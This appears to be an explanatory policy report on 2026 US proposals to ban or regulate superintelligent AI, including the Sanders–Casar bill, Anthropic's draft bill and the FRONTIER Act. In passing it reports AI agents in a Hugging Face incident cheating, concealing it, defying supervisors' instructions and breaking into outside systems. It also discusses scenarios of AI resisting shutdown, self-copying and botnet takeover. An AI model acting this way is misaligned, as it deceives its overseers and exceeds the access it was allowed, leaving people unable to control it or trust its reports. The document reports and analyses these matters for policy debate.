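### Precursors: banned or only monitored

Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

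Accounts differ on what would happen to a system with one of these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban, while Stan calls self-modification a warning sign. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor systems for dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise the removal of those capabilities. These accounts are compatible if a developer could keep a system after removing the dangerous capability, but a company would need to know whether it was breaking the law before then.

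Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. A strict ban on the capacity to deceive would cover almost every chatbot on the market, because any model that can bluff at cards can also deceive people in the ordinary sense of the word. The department would therefore have to specify how much deception, and of what kind, makes a system illegal.

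Self-modification raises a similar problem. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the press release he described this as the capacity of AI to develop new AI "instead of humans". His description concerns what a system can do, whereas ControlAI's British draft bans the act of automating AI research. A company that had a model capable of such research but never used it that way might comply with the British rule and still break the American one. Since AI already does part of the research at leading companies, some current models may be close to the American threshold.

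### A department with power to dissolve companies

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce these rules, with scientific advice from a board of experts. After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Gladstone's action plan had proposed a licensing agency with similar powers two years earlier.

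Neither the plan nor the final approval would necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models. The department would have had to detect it through monitoring, which the bill provides for at every stage of a system's life. Sanders's Senate office says that more than 1,000 agents took part and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Inspectors relying on the company's own reports would not have learned of it any sooner.

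Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this with illegal nuclear weapons work in their summary, though Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes the comparison to press coverage. ControlAI's draft is harsher on individuals, who could face life imprisonment, and more lenient on companies, which would pay a fine and lose the models and hardware involved.

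An American company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means forcing the company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Most American companies get their charters from a state, so the federal government rarely has one to cancel. Requiring a federal charter for advanced AI would give it one. The threat of dissolution would deter a start-up and a giant very differently, because a court might readily close a small AI developer, but a judge or prosecutor might hesitate to close Google when billions of people use its search engine and email.

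The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. As in the British draft, the domestic rules would apply even if the talks failed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause without an international agreement.

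### Who wrote it

Nobody appears to have said publicly which outside groups, if any, advised Sanders and Casar on the text. The Senate's drafting office normally puts senators' bills into legal language. It can start from a senator's idea or an outside group's draft, and the finished text does not show which it used for this bill.

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names two. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and objected to taking the gamble. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thought the present course would most probably end in an existential catastrophe. Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer, and neither man's company has asked for a ban.

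ControlAI is an obvious candidate for a role in the American bill because its own draft also restricts "precursors" and came out 16 days earlier. According to Pinsent Masons, the group says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. That work could be anything from a single briefing to a full draft, and ControlAI has not claimed the American bill, although it did claim the British one.

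The wording leaves open whether the two texts are connected. Both address dangerous weapons, AI that deceives or manipulates people, and AI that improves AI. But the British draft also counts computing capacity and the ability to acquire money as precursors, and Casar's list does not. The word "precursor" is common in arms control, where treaties restrict the precursors of chemical weapons, so two drafters could easily have chosen it independently.

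The rest of the definition has parallels in more than one text. Its first half has a precedent in Hawley's bill, which also refers to cognitive performance. Its second half, on AI that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, is closer to the wording of MIRI's draft treaty than to anything in ControlAI's bill. Sanders and Casar may have drawn on all of these texts or none of them. An early draft or correspondence between an outside group and their offices could show which, but neither is public.

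### The reception in Washington

The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," Common Dreams reports. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He was answering calls for a pause in general and using "superintelligence" as his new name for all AI, but Casar still quoted the remark against him. The remark left little doubt that Trump would veto a ban.

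The administration preferred voluntary measures. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump signed an order in June creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, and in September he announced an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy. The czar would coordinate policy from within the executive branch, while Sanders's department would have a legal duty to stop companies from building certain systems.

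Republicans controlled both chambers in September, and the Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass, noting that Congress had struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules. Some legislators who took the danger seriously asked for measures short of a ban. ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from both parties had urged their leaders earlier that month to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, citing the escapes of AI agents. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, responded to the week's US–China summit by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

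The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for pushing Congress to act but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He did not say in his statement which parts of the bill he would change. Three weeks earlier he had called on Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI, so he does not oppose all binding limits. The lack of an endorsement is a bad sign for the sponsors, because a group that already wants Congress to confront superintelligence should have been among the easiest to win over.

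Opposition from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, was less surprising. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement published on the day of the announcement (ITIF, 2026). He argued that better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. His objection is stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban. The pause would delay all large new models, including any that would have helped medical researchers, while the permanent ban would allow less capable systems once the department approved them. But if the first half of the definition covers models that are already close to the market, the permanent ban would also hold back the benefits he describes.

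Some company leaders wanted more regulation than Trump did, but they did not want this bill. Anthropic was soon circulating its own draft in Congress.

### After the November elections

Sanders and Casar wanted the bill to become a campaign issue. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Common Dreams reports that both sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won back the House and Senate.

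Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. These are the main elements of the Sanders and Casar bill. By then the bill was numbered S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes, who reports that both versions are in committee.

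The result is weak evidence of how voters see a ban. Landes counts roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, but voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Someone who opposes a nearby data centre may have no view on superintelligence. Such votes are somewhat better evidence of support for Sanders's earlier bill to halt construction.

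Neither chamber is likely to act on the bill in the four weeks before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It will then lapse, along with S. 2938 and S. 4214, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it under new numbers. They will lose little, because the bill has made no progress.

More importantly, Democrats will choose the committee chairs in the new Congress. A sympathetic chair could hold a hearing on a ban and put the bill to a committee vote, which Republican chairs could refuse to do. Party leaders would still have to bring it to the floor, and the rejection of the data centre moratorium suggests that many Democrats would not vote for something stricter. In the Senate, supporters would normally need 60 votes to end debate.

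A ban would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, which means two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, a ban cannot become law before his term ends in January 2029, whatever Democratic leaders decide.

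## Anthropic's draft bill, industry lobbying and campaign money

The Sanders and Casar bill would force Anthropic and its competitors to stop developing their most advanced systems. In public essays in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked governments to slow that work without stopping it. Meanwhile, his staff privately offered congressional offices a bill that would require much less than he had called for.

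### The essays on pacing the frontier

The idea had support inside the companies before Amodei took it up. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary.

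In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Since then, he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI research, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

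Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR the same ongoing access as employees, and called on governments to make other companies do the same. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The companies would need government help with some of this, probably because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, the United States would try to coordinate with China. Meanwhile, he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

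Amodei's competitors Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the plan, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The response was less favorable from the United States and China, the two governments whose support he needed. President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's development.

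In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help preserve its lead. Amodei may be sincere, but legislators have good reason to check what his company asks for in private.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law and repeated that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains what each would involve:

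- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
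- A qualified agency would set thresholds of ability, and companies could pass them only if their safety measures had improved to match.

The last principle avoids a weakness of the draft treaties, whose caps on computing power allow stronger models as algorithms improve. But the agency would have to measure ability reliably, and Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds.

The waiting period would slow progress only moderately. If a company takes six months to develop each model with help from the previous one, and could do nothing useful while it waited, each model would take eight or nine months and progress would slow by a quarter to a third. The real delay would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models. Even at nine months per model, capabilities at Anthropic would advance about a third faster than before October 2025, if METR is right that the pace has since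 doubled.

This supports a criticism from Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI, who said nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project, who argued that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one by one could give dangerous work "a stamp of approval".

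Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei describes this and Anthropic's other voluntary measures as experiments, so the company could drop them at any time.

### The FRONTIER Act

The House already had a bill on frontier AI safety when Anthropic circulated its draft bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, with three other sponsors from both parties.

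Outside groups also had a part in this bill. Its central idea is that the government should license private organisations to check AI companies. Fathom (2026), a non-profit, says it developed and championed this model. Policy Gradients traces the idea back to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving an earlier draft. This is evidence that outsiders changed legislative text, which an introduction to Parliament or a friendly speech is not, though Peters did not say which parts changed.

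The bill imposes heavier duties on larger companies. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels.

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly audit |
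| Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. This standard could permit a lot of risk. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and a developer could argue that $20 billion in expected benefits outweighed it. A ban such as Sanders and Casar's does not allow developers to justify risk by pointing to benefits.

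The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same threshold as Hawley's bill, 10²⁶ operations, so both would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. The emergency powers described below would therefore not apply to those models. The act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December. Any bill still unfinished on 3 January will lapse.

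### Anthropic's draft compared with it

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft put a framework the company had published in June into legal language, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft closely resembles the FRONTIER Act but gives the government less power.

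| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies halting a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from an imminent risk | The same |
| Causes that count | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model; escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control |
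| Who checks the largest companies | Verifiers with a government licence | Evaluators who have registered with the Commerce Department |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can halt a model | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Power to write detailed rules | Broad | Almost none |
| State laws it overrides | Rules on disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports | The same subjects, and apparently state orders to halt a model |

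Both would make companies publish safety plans and reports on new models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers.

### Forty-five days, or a judge first

The two texts would work very differently in an emergency. Under both, though, if an evaluator concluded that a model was about to escape its developer's control, the commerce secretary would hear of it within 72 hours.

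Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could then issue a provisional order that took effect on delivery, without advance notice if the danger was too close to allow it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would have another 30 days to decide. Since the order would lapse after 45 days at most, a developer that waited until day 10 to request a hearing could leave the secretary only five days to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a fresh finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

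Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review the provisional order until there was a final one. A mistaken or vindictive secretary could therefore stop a company's most important product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

Anthropic's draft protects developers against this by requiring the department to persuade a judge in Washington, D.C., first. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the department would also have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought this would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. Mowshowitz collected Calvin's comments and those of other critics in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

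Anthropic has reason to fear officials with broad powers. The Pentagon banned the company in February 2026, and in June the government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought someone who took safety seriously might still limit these powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly.

But the FRONTIER Act already contains some protection against improvised intervention. It would bar any federal official, including the president, from halting a model over an imminent catastrophe except through the procedure above. The secretary would have to give written reasons and state what the company could do to get the order lifted. Anthropic could have supported those limits and asked for faster access to a judge, instead of proposing that the government must win in court before it can act.

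### Evaluators without licences

Both texts let companies choose who checks them. Anthropic's draft also lets them pay the evaluator, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That rule stops a company from buying a favourable report, but the company can still hire someone else next time, so an evaluator who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

A licence is meant to counter this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had warned the company and recommended a proper remedy. Bullock called licensing the "bare minimum" and expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Leaving out licensing is particularly odd for Anthropic, since Clark had helped propose licensed private regulators three years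 earlier.

Bullock also found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would keep auditors employed continuously and give them better access to information, although he thought the access clause needed more work and might violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. He considered the draft "pretty reasonable" compared with what other leading AI companies had offered.

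### The state laws Anthropic had supported

In an essay in June, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which require frontier developers to disclose safety information. The company's draft federal bill would override state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act would also do this, and its sponsors name all three laws as targets.

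Anthropic's June framework accepted overriding state law only if Congress passed rules at least as strong as the strongest ones the framework proposed. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework covered models above 10²⁵ operations and let governments block those with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The October draft requires an imminent risk, which is much harder to show, so by the company's own test it should not have overridden state law.

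Calvin objected most strongly to a clause that appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend an AI model. California could then do nothing about a dangerous model in a San Francisco laboratory if the commerce secretary chose not to go to court. This would matter a great deal under an administration that opposes slowing AI down.

### The promise to rewrite

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. He said the company had shared the text with a small number of offices that wanted to see its ideas in legal form, and that the text did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

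He promised to revise the override so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He agreed that the bar for court orders must not be so high that the government never uses them, but defended leaving the decision to a judge, comparing it with urgent workplace-safety cases. Mowshowitz answered that workplace-safety law lets a court halt dangerous work before hearing from the employer, and that a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible.

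They also disagreed about the damage threshold, which Anthropic had copied from California law. Mowshowitz argued that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything, because it killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. That is a fair objection to the power to halt models, but a weaker one to the reporting rules, since Cimino said the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

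Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, asked how Anthropic could still consider its June proposals sufficient after the summer's incidents. Cimino said the company was working on stricter incident reporting, ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", and how a government could adjust the pace of the whole industry.

Amodei's November essay is closer to the critics' position than to the October draft. He asks for licensed testers and a power to block models, and he does not mention an imminent catastrophe. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

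The criticism may well have changed Anthropic's position, because Cimino had responded to it by promising to revise one of these points. But the elections had also made it harder to pass a bill overriding state AI laws, which Democrats mostly resist. Bullock praised the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it, since the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported. He suggested that someone write the law Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

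Anthropic's lobbying on other bills has varied. In Massachusetts it supported a state AI safety bill alongside Encode and the Secure AI Project, while OpenAI wrote to legislators to object, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In the US Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. Semafor reported that companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the unpublished text. Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. That report relied on unnamed sources and does not show what Anthropic wanted to change.

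### What companies spend on lobbying

American law requires organisations that do significant federal lobbying to report their spending every quarter. Those reports show how quickly the AI companies increased their spending on federal lobbying.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | About $3 million |
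| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | About $3.1 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose elevenfold in two years, but Meta still spent more than eight times as much. The comparison exaggerates Meta's effort on AI, because Meta also lobbies about privacy, competition and children's safety, and companies do not have to break down their totals by subject. The filings also leave out much of the activity described in this section, because a chief executive's essay does not count as lobbying, nor does advertising that urges voters to support a bill.

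### Two sides in the midterms

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs. These committees can raise unlimited money to support or attack candidates as long as they do not coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, the largest of the groups opposed to state AI rules, launched in August 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. It says it wants one national framework instead of many state laws. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress.

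Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such non-profits do not generally have to name their donors, and the public knows about this gift because Anthropic announced it. A committee linked to the group then spent about $450,000 supporting Bores, who still criticised Anthropic's draft bill in October.

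Meta separately put $65 million into politics and then withdrew $25 million, according to the reporter Teddy Schleifer, whom Mowshowitz quotes. That left $40 million, twice Anthropic's gift. One commentator took the withdrawal as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing confidence, but Meta may instead have found fewer races worth funding.

These sums show that the industry was paying for both sides of the argument about regulation, and that the side opposed to state rules began with far more money. They are not final totals for the campaign. Leading the Future's figure covers money raised in 2025, some of which it could keep for later elections, and Public First Action could raise more from other donors. Neither Anthropic nor the committees it funded asked candidates to support a ban on superintelligence.

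### Who pays for the safety groups

The groups that want stricter limits depend mostly on a few wealthy donors. The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million.

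American tax law limits how charities can use such wealth. They cannot support candidates, and a charity that chooses the numerical limit on lobbying can spend at most $1 million a year on it. They can spend much more on research, public education and fellowships, which helps explain why safety funders rely on these channels.

Some donors also have a financial interest in the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Critics say such donors could profit from rules that large companies can afford and small competitors cannot. That may be true of licensing, but the prospect of profit is a much weaker explanation for supporting a halt. Tallinn has also funded MIRI, whose draft treaty would close down most of Anthropic's business.

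### Horizon's fellows

Placing staff in government costs little compared with an election campaign. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside about $3 million for Horizon's first group of fellows in 2022.

In October 2023 Politico described Horizon as part of a billionaire's network that had spread through Washington. Horizon's fellows were working for bodies that would write AI rules, including the Senate Commerce Committee. Critics told Politico that the funder's concern about human extinction could draw attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms. They also objected that the public would not expect a private foundation to pay people who advised legislators.

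Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda, that its funders did not choose the fellows, and that the offices where fellows worked directed what they did. These rules prevent a donor from giving orders, but Horizon selects the candidates, so it could still change the advice that legislators hear by favouring people who worry about certain risks. Finding out whether that happened would require comparing what offices with and without fellows went on to do.

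Technology companies have used the same channel. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting six AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association also said that donors had no say in which fellows went to which offices. Congressional offices accept fellows from both sources because they have few experts of their own, which is also why British peers accept briefings.

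### RAND and the executive order

RAND, a large research organisation that works mainly for the US government, may have had more direct influence. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft the order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological risks.

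A few days before Biden signed, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told staff that the National Security Council and the departments of defence and homeland security were deeply worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had asked RAND for several analyses, according to a recording Politico obtained. Matheny had worked in the Biden White House until 2022, so he knew many of the officials. Critics argued that a wealthy funder's priorities were entering federal policy through a trusted adviser. RAND replied that officials had asked for its help and that its funders did not determine its conclusions.

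RAND was responding to a request from officials who were already worried, whereas Gladstone had to persuade officials first. RAND could still have influenced details of the order, such as which companies had to report, even if it had no part in the decision to act. Other researchers and some AI companies were also recommending closer oversight of large training runs in 2023. Outsiders cannot tell which requirements depended on RAND's advice unless they see the successive drafts of the order.

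President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Legislators have since used its threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

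## The arguments for and against binding limits

People who want binding limits on superintelligence fear a mistake that no later government could undo, whereas President Trump could cancel Biden's reporting rules for large training runs with one order. Their opponents think the danger is too uncertain to justify the burden of limits, or expect limits to make matters worse.

### Acting before a loss of control

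In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an article for the London defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, while a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. If people lost control of such a system, they might never regain it, so a law passed after the first failure would be too late. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, adds that no technical solution is in sight and cites Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

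Browne recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. AI researchers have no such calculation for superintelligence, and two of the most prominent, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn that it could cause human extinction.

Without a calculated probability, nobody can show that the danger is large, which also weakens the case for a ban. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have called it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability, since there are no past cases to learn from. Governments therefore have to rely on opinions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

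An irreversible harm may justify precautions even if its probability is low. A 5% chance of extinction is arguably worse than a 50% chance of damage that a later law could repair. But the probability has to be more than negligible, and both sides are making informed guesses about whether it is.

### Whether companies can stop by themselves

Some executives share the worry but say they cannot act on it alone. Amodei wrote in September that regulation was the best way to slow the industry because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. A company that stops by itself may lose customers, staff and investors to competitors that carry on. Miotti argues that even if one scientist worked out how to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from building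 it without that knowledge.

The Trump administration and its allies have little patience with AI companies that call for rules. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and pointed out that they could face enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told worried companies to "just stop" and said the government already had enough tools to deal with such problems, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026).

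Sacks is right that any company can stop, but he does not answer Amodei's point that one company stopping would not make the world much safer. The threat of damages works for accidents that a company could pay for and survive, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no courts to sue in. The government's tools are also makeshift. When officials made Anthropic suspend its models in June, they had to use export-control law, which restricts who may have a technology but does not stop a company from training a more dangerous model.

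Competition puts pressure on existing promises too. Browne notes that AISI tests models only when their developers agree, and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how little anyone can do when a developer does not. Voluntary commitments do have the advantage that companies can revise them in weeks, while a statute may keep an outdated number in force for years. This is a good reason to let a regulator set the details, but it does little to justify omitting penalties.

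### A ban on one kind of system

Supporters of a ban say it would not affect most AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) bases this argument on research into arms control. Treaties work best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when armies and businesses do not already depend on it, because inspections then expose fewer secrets. AI in general meets neither condition, but superintelligence might meet both, because developing it would need the largest data centres and no hospital or bank relies on it yet.

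Until late in development, work on superintelligence may look much like work on a better assistant, so ControlAI's British draft could apply to many ordinary models. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that cheaper training, or training spread across many sites, would make the two kinds of work harder to tell apart.

### The race as a two-player game

The objection governments hear most often is that a country that stops developing superintelligence will hand the lead to its rivals. Trump relies on this argument. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that shortly after the Statement on Superintelligence came out, the head of Alibaba announced plans for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

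Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, built a model to find out when this argument holds. In it, two countries each decide whether to race or pause. A country that races develops faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, which harms both countries equally. A country that pauses develops more slowly and safely.

A safe win is worth 1 and coming second is worth 0. *C* measures how bad losing control is on the same scale, so *C* = 5 means a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. If the countries are evenly matched, the model's formula gives a country that races while its rival pauses an 82% chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*), or 0.57 when *C* = 1. The table gives the payoffs for country A, and country B faces the same choice.

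| Country A's choice | *C* = 1, B pauses | *C* = 1, B races | *C* = 5, B pauses | *C* = 5, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.33 |

When *C* = 1, country A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 0.28 each, when each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what opponents of a national ban have in mind. An agreement would survive only if the penalty for cheating were large enough to cancel the gain.

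When *C* = 5, each country's best choice depends on what its rival does. A mutual pause is stable because neither country gains by breaking it, but a race is also stable because neither gains by stopping alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. For evenly matched countries, the dilemma begins at about *C* = 1.6, and above about *C* = 8.9 a country should pause even if its rival races. Between those values, a country that expects its rival to race would be making a mistake by pausing without an agreement, so the critics are right about that case even if a treaty would work.

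The formula also shows how much trust an agreement needs. At *C* = 2, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to do the same. At *C* = 5, a 20% chance is enough. Leaders who think the harm from losing control would only somewhat exceed the benefit of a safe win would need excellent inspections, while those who think the harm would be far greater could accept patchy ones. Katzke and Futerman make the same point without numbers, arguing that verification need not be perfect.

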